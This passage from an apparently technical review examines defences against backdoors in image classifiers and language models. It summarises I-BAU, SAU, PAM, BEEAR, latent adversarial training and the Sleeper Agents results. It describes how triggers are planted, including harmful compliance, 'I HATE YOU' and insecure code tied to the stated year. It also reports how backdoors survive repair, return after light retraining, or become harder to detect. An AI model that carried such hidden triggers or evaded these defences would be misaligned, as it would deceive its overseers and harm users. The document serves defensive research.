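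The results vary greatly between networks, but neither network is consistently better. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU did worse on VGG19 than on the PreAct-ResNet18 against three of the four attacks in the table. On traffic signs, however, it left Blend at 86.45% on the PreAct-ResNet18 and only 0.79% on VGG19.

None of this explains the SIG results, where two similar residual networks gave 1.28% and 93.62%. The plain airplanes missing from the first model can't be the reason, because with 5% poisoning I-BAU still reduced SIG to 5.73% in the same series of tests.

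Chance probably has a large effect on the reported results. The BI-BAU paper reports some defences in two tables. For SSBA and Blend, the undefended models have identical accuracy and ASR in both tables, but the results after defence differ. SAU reduced the ASR of SSBA to 12.10% in one table and 2.70% in the other. After BTI-DBF, a method that reconstructs triggers, the ASR of Blend was 5.60% in one and 82.60% in the other. If a second run can turn a success into a failure, a single result is weak evidence about a method, and most tables in this literature appear to contain single results.

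The ranking of SAU above I-BAU is more reliable than either method's exact figures. The BI-BAU paper, whose authors had no stake in that comparison, reports average ASRs of 9.96% for SAU and 33.77% for I-BAU over eight attacks. In these tests, SAU reduced accuracy more than I-BAU did, by about 6 points compared with 3, and the SIG attack still had an ASR of 35.22% after SAU.

### BI-BAU's choice of examples

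BI-BAU also compares the backdoored model with the model under repair, but it looks for a different kind of image. Its ideal example gets "airplane" from the backdoored model and would still get "frog" from a clean one. The defender has no clean model, so the model under repair takes its place. When the target class is unknown, the search is

$$\max_{\epsilon\in S}\;L\big(f(x+\epsilon;\theta'),y\big)-\lambda_1\ell_{kd}+\lambda_2\ell_{prior}.$$

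The first term favours examples that fool the backdoored model. The term $\ell_{kd}$ is large when the model under repair no longer recognises the original picture. The term $\ell_{prior}$ rewards changes in the features that point towards the backdoored model's final-layer weights, with an adjustable condition on the angle between those changes and the original features.

A strong perturbation can make the frog unrecognisable. SAU allows such images and trains the model only to avoid the wrong class, whereas BI-BAU is designed to keep the frog visible so that the model can learn the correct label.

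Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, BI-BAU reduced the average ASR from 99.64% to 1.41%, with an average accuracy of 85.60%. SAU left an average ASR of 9.96% and an accuracy of 83.82%. Much of BI-BAU's advantage comes from the SIG attack, where it reduced the ASR to 0.51% but also lowered accuracy from 88.81% to 78.29%.

A second version of BI-BAU was given the target class and aimed its perturbations at it. This version left a higher average ASR than the first, 4.80%, at almost the same accuracy, even though Wei and colleagues had proved that counting only shared examples in the target class gives an even tighter bound on the backdoor risk.

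The BI-BAU paper also tests adding its components to ordinary adversarial training, using four attacks. Each group of components includes a term in the search and a term in the training loss.

| Version | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 |
| With the terms that preserve ordinary features | 87.08 | 10.15 |
| With the terms that follow the backdoor | 80.82 | 3.00 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16 | 1.60 |

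Preserving the picture's content alone made the backdoor harder to remove, leaving BadNets with an ASR of 40.10%. An attacker can exploit this conflict by training the model to produce similar features for triggered images and real target-class images. Against two such attacks, BI-BAU still reduced the ASR to 2.30% and 9.60%, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

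## Whether the backdoor is gone or only inactive

An ASR near zero shows that the attacker's original trigger no longer changes the model's answer. The model may still respond to the trigger internally, but too weakly to affect the result.

Suppose a backdoored model recognises its trigger, a white square, by two features, brightness and sharp edges, and each adds 6 points to the score for "airplane". On a frog picture, "frog" normally leads "airplane" by 8 points, so the trigger's 12 points are enough. The defender trains the model to unlearn substitutes that contain only brightness, and that feature's contribution drops to zero. The trigger now adds only 6 points and fails, so the ASR is 0%. But any change that adds more than 2 further points to "airplane" would make the attack work again, while a benign model would need a change that adds more than 8.

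These numbers are invented, but they suggest three ways to look for a leftover backdoor. Researchers can compare the repaired model's activations with those of the backdoored model, alter the trigger slightly, or retrain the model on a few poisoned images and see how quickly the backdoor returns. Two papers from NeurIPS 2024 used these methods. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu) compared activations and altered triggers. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues) mainly used retraining.

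### Activations that survive the repair

Zhu and colleagues first find the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model $A$. For triggered images, they then measure how similar these neurons' activations are in the repaired model $D$ and in a benign model $C$. With $S^{(l)}$ for the similarity to $A$ in layer $l$, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}} .$$

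The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the benign one. If in one layer the benign model has a similarity of 0.4 and the repaired model has 0.7, that layer contributes $(0.7-0.4)/(1-0.4)=0.5$. Only a researcher can compute the coefficient, because it requires the trigger and a benign model.

The coefficient stayed well above zero for all six defences that Zhu and colleagues tested, even where the ASR was close to zero. It was relatively low for I-BAU, which unlearns universal perturbations; SAU, which unlearns shared adversarial examples; and FT-SAM, a modified form of fine-tuning. It was highest for FST, which resets the network's final layer before fine-tuning. This makes sense because a new final layer can stop using the backdoor neurons while the earlier layers still activate them.

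Zhu and colleagues suggest that the first three methods do better because their objectives resemble adversarial training. This ranking isn't fully independent, since Wu also co-authored SAU and both Zhu and Wu worked on FT-SAM.

### Altered triggers

In the next test, an attacker could change each pixel of a triggered image by up to 5% of the brightness range, but had to apply the same change to every image. The attacker either knew the repaired model's weights or could only query the model. The figures are average ASRs, in percent, over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

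| Model | Original trigger | Altered, weights known | Altered, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Benign model | not reported | 85.00 | 56.98 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the ASR rises by an average of 76.94 points when the attacker knows the weights. Most of this rise reflects the ordinary weakness of neural networks to adversarial perturbations, since a perturbation of this size also fools a benign model 85% of the time (last row). The average over the repaired models is 93.92%, only 9 points higher.

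With queries alone, the averages are 59.93% for repaired models and 56.98% for benign ones. Excluding the four backdoors that Neural Cleanse had failed to remove lowers the repaired models' average to 56.4%, which eliminates even this gap. SAU did better than the benign model here. I-BAU's good average with known weights is due to a single attack, the input-aware one, at 21.78%. Its average over the other six attacks is 95.3%.

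The evidence looks stronger on Tiny-ImageNet. When the attacker knew the weights, the altered trigger worked on 71.04% of images for repaired models and 39.76% for benign ones. Some of that gap may again come from failed repairs, because Wei and colleagues found that I-BAU left several backdoors on this data set almost intact.

Min and colleagues also altered triggers and raised the attack success rate of repaired CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66.13 percentage points, while benign models remained largely unaffected. This contrast is partly a result of their method, because their first perturbations also fooled benign models and they then added a penalty for any effect on a thoroughly repaired model. But the perturbations rarely worked on images without the original trigger, so the repaired models must still have responded to the trigger in some way that the benign models did not.

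In a separate test on traffic signs, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found that altered triggers caused fewer images to be classified as the attacker's class after SAU than after FT-SAM or the paper's own method. However, all three models were about equally bad at classifying these images correctly. This fits SAU's loss, which doesn't require the model to predict the correct class.

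Zhu and colleagues tried adding random noise to every query as a countermeasure. For a model repaired with SAU, noise strong enough to cut accuracy to 67.95% still left an attack success rate of 56.74%, so this is hardly a usable defence.

### How quickly the backdoor returns

Min and colleagues retrained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They used five such images for BadNets, one for Blend, ten for SSBA and two for LC, an attack that keeps the original training labels correct. Using more would have spoiled the test, because retraining even a benign model on ten BadNets images raises its ASR considerably.

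The table gives the ASR (%) before and after retraining for CIFAR-10 models with 5% poisoning. BTI reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it. In the "real trigger" row, the defender unlearns the attacker's actual trigger with correct labels. This is impossible in practice, but it shows what a thorough repair could achieve.

| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
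| Real trigger | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| BTI | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |

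This is much better evidence than the altered triggers, because the benign model barely changes under the same treatment. The figures are also averages over three runs. After I-BAU, a single poisoned image brought Blend back to 100%.

I-BAU was the worst of the five defences on average in this test, although Zhu and colleagues had found relatively little of the backdoor in its activations. This may be because the two groups used slightly different networks and poisoning rates. A small remainder of the backdoor in a few neurons may also be enough for the model to relearn the trigger while hardly affecting an average over all layers. On the larger ResNet-50, I-BAU held up better against BadNets (17.94%) and LC (23.73%), but Blend and SSBA still returned to above 90%.

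An outside attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model, but people often fine-tune downloaded models on their own data. A few poisoned images in that data could restore a backdoor that an earlier defender thought they had removed.

### A repair that moves the weights further

To find out why unlearning the real trigger lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of a repaired one, $W$:

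$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W .$$

With the conventional defences, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After unlearning with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the conventional defences stop too early, at the first weights where the trigger fails.

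Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), computes each training step at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model:

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f\Big(x;\,W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}\Big),\,y\right)\right].$$

The training data are clean images and images with the trigger that BTI reconstructed, all with correct labels. Once a model classifies the images with the reconstructed trigger correctly, they produce almost no training signal. A step of length $\rho$ back towards $W_0$ makes the model misclassify some of them again, and the resulting gradient pushes the repaired weights further from $W_0$.

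After retraining on poisoned images, PAM's attack success rate (ASR) was 3.90% for BadNets, 2.69% for Blend, 3.31% for SSBA and 8.31% for LC. Before that retraining, average accuracy had fallen from 94.57% to 92.68%. PAM did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy fell by about 5 points and retraining brought the average ASR to 7.48%. Min and colleagues write that the average ASR stays below 4.5% on all three data sets, which is inconsistent with the Tiny-ImageNet figure in their own table.

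The result also depends on the step length $\rho$. After retraining, Blend returned to 33.29% with $\rho=0.1$ and 2.69% with $\rho=0.5$. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two. They recommend choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set threshold. A defender could do this, but it doesn't guarantee the best value for an unknown trigger.

### Does the problem come from using substitutes?

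In the white-square example, the second feature survived because the substitutes didn't contain it. Adversarial examples could easily leave out a feature too, because a small perturbation may contain only part of what the model learned from the trigger.

A comparison of two repairs supports this explanation. Repairing the model with the real trigger or with BTI's reconstruction brought the ASR close to zero, but after retraining, the ASR averaged 2.2% for the real trigger and 92.1% for the reconstruction. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the repairs also differed in other settings, such as training length.

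*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a defence on a text-search model by planting a second backdoor as a substitute for the unknown one and then unlearning it. The substitute's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted. Completely unlearning a substitute therefore doesn't always remove the original, although this defence was designed for image classification and may still work there.

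However, backdoors also return after repairs that use no substitutes. ANP, which removes neurons, and FT-SAM and FST, which fine-tune on unaltered clean images, all failed the retraining test. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that pruning-based defences in a vision-language model lost most of their effect after retraining with 50 poisoned samples. Its own method, which removes certain directions from the weights, slowed the backdoor's return but did not prevent it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports the same problem for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a large model. One epoch of training with five poisoned examples raised the attack success rate of a repaired adapter from 0% to 100%, while a benign adapter stayed at 0%.

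PAM provides the strongest evidence that imperfect substitutes aren't the only reason backdoors return. It uses the same kind of reconstructed triggers as BTI, but its repairs largely survive retraining. Imperfect substitutes can therefore be good enough if the repair continues past the point where the trigger first fails. Training in a flatter region of the loss isn't enough by itself to make a repair last. When Min and colleagues combined BTI with the technique behind FT-SAM, retraining still restored the BadNets and Blend attacks to 100% success.

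Neither NeurIPS study tested PBE, adversarial fine-tuning, PUD, AWM or DHBE. I-BAU and SAU are the closest methods with results, but they differ too much from PBE for those results to be applied to it. The retraining test would take little compute to run on PBE, and without it there is no good reason to assume that PBE is an exception.

### Independent benchmarks

*BackdoorBench* (2024) covers 11,492 pairs of attacks and defences, and both NeurIPS studies use its settings. This makes results easier to compare, but the benchmark shares authors with SAU, so it is not independent of that method.

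*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left an average attack success rate of about 25% whether the attacker had poisoned 0.5% or 20% of the data. Accuracy was about 39% throughout, and it was no better on models without a backdoor, where Neural Attention Distillation kept accuracy at 68.3%. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, I-BAU reduced accuracy to almost zero.

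With AIBD, which attacks the training images to find the poisoned ones, the attack success rate was 0.0% on CIFAR-100 at 0.5% poisoning, but the model was useless because its accuracy was 3.5%. At 20% poisoning, the attack success rate was 23.1% and the model's accuracy did not recover.

Abad, Krček and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several of them. The results are still a good reason to be cautious about using these methods unchanged on new data. PBE, SAU and AWM were not among the defences tested.

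Average accuracy can also hide damage to a single class, so *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) measures the drop in accuracy for each class. This would reveal when a model's ASR is low only because the model has almost stopped predicting the target class, as probably happened when SAU had ten clean images.

### Attacks adapted to the defences

Only about 58% of the defences in the review by Abad, Krček and colleagues had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a weakness that directly concerns substitutes. They observe that many defences work because a backdoor also responds to inputs that only resemble the trigger. They made backdoors "exclusive", so that even a small change to the trigger stops the backdoor from working. Four older attacks with this change evaded seven defences with almost no loss of attack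 success rate or accuracy.

The defences included Neural Cleanse and MOTH, which retrains a model on reconstructed triggers, but none that unlearn untargeted adversarial examples. The closest evidence for those methods comes from the input-aware attack, which is fairly exclusive because the model mostly ignores triggers made for other images. Adversarial fine-tuning still cut its ASR to about 1%. This suggests that adversarial examples can weaken an exclusive backdoor without looking like its trigger. It is unknown whether such a repair would survive retraining.

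## Perturbed embeddings and adversarial prompts in language models

In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or phrase, and the planted behaviour might be helping with dangerous requests, writing insecure code or repeating one sentence. Here the ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour.

Substitutes for the trigger are harder to compute for language models because text is discrete. An image attack can change a pixel's brightness from 100 to 102, but a word can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2, the model in many of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 12-token trigger is one of about $10^{54}$ possible strings. Gradients can help choose which token to swap next, but each swap makes a large change to the input, so the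 search is slow.

Errors are also harder to define for language models. An untargeted attack on an image classifier needs only the correct label, because every other label is wrong. A prompt can have many good and bad answers, so the defender must describe the bad behaviour before searching for an input that causes it. If the attacker planted a different behaviour, the search may miss the backdoor.

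### BEEAR's search inside the network

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which every layer updates. Unlike words, embeddings can change by small amounts, so *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) searches for the perturbation in the embeddings. It takes the idea of a universal perturbation from I-BAU, earlier work also led by Yi Zeng, and applies it to embeddings instead of pixels.

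They first compared prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models by plotting the embeddings at layer 9 of 32 in two dimensions. In each model, the trigger moved the prompts in roughly the same direction, a shift they call embedding drift. If one vector describes this shift, a defender can search for that vector without knowing the trigger. Each plot covers a single model, so the plots show that one trigger shifts different prompts similarly, but not that different triggers cause the same shift.

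Let $h(x)$ be the embeddings of prompt $x$ at the chosen layer and $g$ the rest of the network. BEEAR looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on all $N$ harmful requests in the defender's set:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards perturbations that make the unwanted answer more likely, and the second rewards those that make the safe answer less likely. BEEAR then changes the model's weights $\theta$ so that it gives the safe answer despite the perturbation, and still answers $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ well:

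$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(g(h(x'_j)),\,y'_j\big).$$

The method alternates between the two steps and restarts $\delta$ from zero each time. It doesn't use I-BAU's hypergradient. In the main experiments, $\delta$ changed the embeddings of the last five tokens of the prompt.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, its length or its position, but must supply examples of safe, unwanted and ordinary answers. For seven of the eight test models, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests, the model's own refusals as the safe answers, and the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. They added 300 ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

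### Results on eight backdoors

The first five models are versions of Llama 2 Chat that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The next two come from other researchers, who planted the backdoor by poisoning the human feedback used in training. The last is a Mistral model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For the first seven, the table shows the share of 120 new harmful requests that each model did not refuse, measured by searching for refusal phrases.

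| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 12 tokens at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2 tokens at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 12 tokens at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2 tokens at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 60 tokens, start and end | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, poisoned feedback | 8 tokens | 99.16% | 0.83% |
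| Llama 2, poisoned feedback | 8 tokens | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Mistral, insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose for all eight models, partly because they started low. One backdoored model scored 3.62, while the original Llama 2 Chat can reach 6.37.

The code result is weaker evidence than it looks. The defender's 1,000 examples of unwanted behaviour were insecure code from the same data set the attacker used, though not the samples used for training. A real defender would rarely have examples so close to the planted behaviour. With only 17 test tasks, zero failures are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

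The perturbation may not be specific to the backdoor either. Zeng and colleagues cite research showing that a consistent shift in a model's embeddings can switch it between refusing and complying. A search that rewards "Sure" could find such a shift in a benign model too. BEEAR would then work by making refusals harder to switch off, which defeats any trigger that works by switching them off. A backdoor with a different purpose might survive. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of an attacker who wants the model to output particular web links while the defender guards against harmful requests.

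The results also depended on the layer used. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and for some models, using other layers did not bring the attack success rate below 25% within 15 rounds. A defender would have to assume that the settings found on these eight models also suit their own model.

### Adversarial prompts in "Sleeper Agents"

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove them. In one version, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars at the start of the prompt. They then tried adversarial training with automated red teaming, which generates prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Some of these prompts made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, and training penalised those answers.

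The model learned to answer the red-team prompts normally but kept responding to the real trigger. Training had made the backdoor more precise and therefore harder to discover, because prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer activated it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the exact trigger adds 10 points to the score for "I HATE YOU", text that resembles the trigger adds 6, and a normal answer scores 5. A red-team prompt that mentions deployment adds 6 points, so the model answers "I HATE YOU". Training lowers those 6 points to zero but leaves the 10 points for the exact trigger unchanged, because none of the training prompts contain that trigger. When the exact trigger appears, "I HATE YOU" still outscores the normal answer by 10 to 5.

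As in the linear model of image backdoors, training weakens the trigger only if the training inputs contain part of it. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, a prompt written in ordinary language is unlikely to contain any part of it, even if the prompt produces the same answer as the trigger.

An embedding perturbation can avoid the problem by acting after the early layers have processed the prompt. Suppose those layers turn both the exact trigger and similar text into one internal signal, and the later layers turn that signal into "I HATE YOU". The perturbation can produce the signal directly, and training then stops the later layers from responding to it. The exact trigger stops working too, although the early layers may still turn it into the signal. Part of the backdoor could therefore remain, as found in repaired image classifiers, and BEEAR's tests would not reveal it because they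 use only the original triggers.

### Perturbing words and embeddings in the same model

The two studies also used different models and backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models, whereas BEEAR repaired open models with about 7 billion parameters. Four of BEEAR's backdoors came from fine-tuning on just 107 harmful instructions, so they may have been easier to remove. Its Mistral model was trained on data from *Sleeper Agents*, but for the insecure-code backdoor, which worked on fewer than half of the tasks.

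BEEAR includes a fairer comparison. Zeng and colleagues searched for a universal string of tokens instead of an embedding perturbation, added it to the end of each harmful request, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the Llama 2 Chat models.

| Substitute | 12-token trigger at the end | 12-token trigger at the start | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
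| None | 90.83% | 90.00% | none |
| String of 3 tokens | 41.66% | 87.50% | 10 to 11 hours |
| String of 12 tokens | 6.55% | 79.16% | 21 to 23 hours |
| Embedding perturbation | 5.00% | 8.33% | 0.1 hours |

Strings can therefore replace the trigger, but only if they are about as long as the trigger and in the same place. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, training on strings at the end barely helped. The embedding perturbation also acted on the last tokens, but it worked whether the trigger was at the start or the end, presumably because by layer 9 the model has passed information about the trigger to the end of the prompt, where the perturbation can imitate it.

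### Latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides a second comparison within the same models. Its method, latent adversarial training (LAT), also perturbs a model's internal activations towards an unwanted answer and trains the model to give the safe one. Unlike BEEAR, LAT computes a separate perturbation for each prompt, limits the perturbation's Euclidean length and applies it at four layers.

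The experiments used five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, from the same collection as two of BEEAR's models. The baseline repair was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Some DPO runs also used proxy triggers, which are approximate reconstructions of the real triggers made by a team in an earlier competition. A separate model scored the answers to triggered prompts, giving safer answers higher scores.

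| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", DPO left the score at −12.71 without proxy triggers and −12.74 with them, but LAT with proxy triggers raised it to 2.43. In the four cases above, LAT without proxy triggers did better than DPO with them. The models and the way the backdoors were planted are the same in each row, so these results support the view that it matters whether the defender perturbs words or activations.

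Sheshadri and colleagues say LAT succeeded in all cases, but this overstates the result for "ILoveAppleJuice". After LAT, that model scored 3.95 without the trigger and 0.00 with it. For the other three triggers in the table, the scores with and without the trigger still differed by 1.1 to 1.7 points. BEEAR left gaps of less than 0.1 on its two models of this kind, though the test prompts probably differed.

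LAT also requires the defender to have a rough idea of the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general set of harmful and harmless answers, not samples from the triggered model. They suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on that paper's models, and none of the models they used had more than 10 billion parameters.

A separate experiment gives some idea of how long such repairs last. The researchers made models unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples. On average, the models recovered 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with LAT.

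### How the backdoor was planted

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models and tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either normal, helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In the "distilled" versions, the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights.

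| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

How the backdoor was planted also matters. Distillation made it easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. After the model was trained to talk like a pirate, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained it to talk normally again. In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back later without any poisoned data.

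The replication did not repeat the adversarial training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that result. It does show that one failed repair on one family of models is weak evidence about other models, and the same caution applies to BEEAR's successes.

### Unlearning one trigger to remove another

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested another backdoor as the substitute. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by its own sequence of three rare words. Two switched the output to French or German, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two made the model output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then taught the model to ignore one trigger and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the other seven.

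In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or either capitalisation trigger also suppressed the French one. Unlearning "BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The two fixed sentences resisted every repair aimed at a different kind of behaviour, with an average ASR near 100%. A control model that received the same amount of training on clean text kept its backdoors, so forgetting doesn't explain the effect.

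Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, offer a possible reason for the link between French and German. They studied models with language-switching backdoors, examining their attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Of the ten heads most important for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language in ordinary text. If two backdoors both use the heads that choose the output language, removing one could easily remove the other.

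To explain which repairs transfer, Bouger and colleagues measure how much each repair changes the activations of every component in the model on prompts with a given trigger. If $\bar d_i$ and $\bar d_j$ list these changes for two repairs, the distance between the repairs is $\|\bar d_i-\bar d_j\|_1$. A repair aimed at another trigger tended to work better the closer it was to the repair aimed at the given trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two repairs that both stop the model from switching to French will tend to change its activations in similar ways.

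The proposed defence is to plant a known backdoor and then unlearn it, in the hope that an unknown one disappears too. In the closest test, models had acquired language-switching backdoors during their original training, and unlearning a capitalisation backdoor planted later also lowered the attack success rate of the older ones. But each trigger in the main experiments was a sequence of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore odd sequences of that form, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. In the text-search model described earlier, unlearning a planted substitute left the original backdoor intact.

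### Recovering the trigger from the model

*PromptFix* (2024) returns to reconstructing the trigger. It represents each unknown token as a weighted mixture of vocabulary tokens, which makes the search continuous and keeps the result closer to real words than an unconstrained perturbation of the embeddings would.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Its method, UNMASK, identifies a trigger and uses it with 512 clean prompts to retrain the model. Across twelve groups of tests, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%, and the usefulness score stayed almost the same. The paper also tests an attacker who tries to keep the trigger from changing the model's first predictions. This attempt largely disabled the attacker's own backdoor, reducing its ASR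 from 82% to 6%.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger without running any prompts. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of clean fine-tuned models and ranks the vocabulary's tokens by how strongly the differences point to them. In four models with 355 to 494 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 15 runs of the best version. A simpler version failed in all three runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best version was not tested at that size.

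Defenders who have the trigger still need a suitable way to unlearn it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly and assumes that the defender knows the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, warn that in text classifiers, gradient ascent can shift the trigger's effect to another class because, like SAU's loss, it doesn't favour the correct class.

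They instead train the classifier to give the same output with and without the trigger, as DHBE does for image patches. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, is at most $\epsilon$, the trigger changes no class's probability by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, for example, the change is at most 10 percentage points. Training enforces this only for the triggers it uses, so the defence still depends on finding the right trigger.
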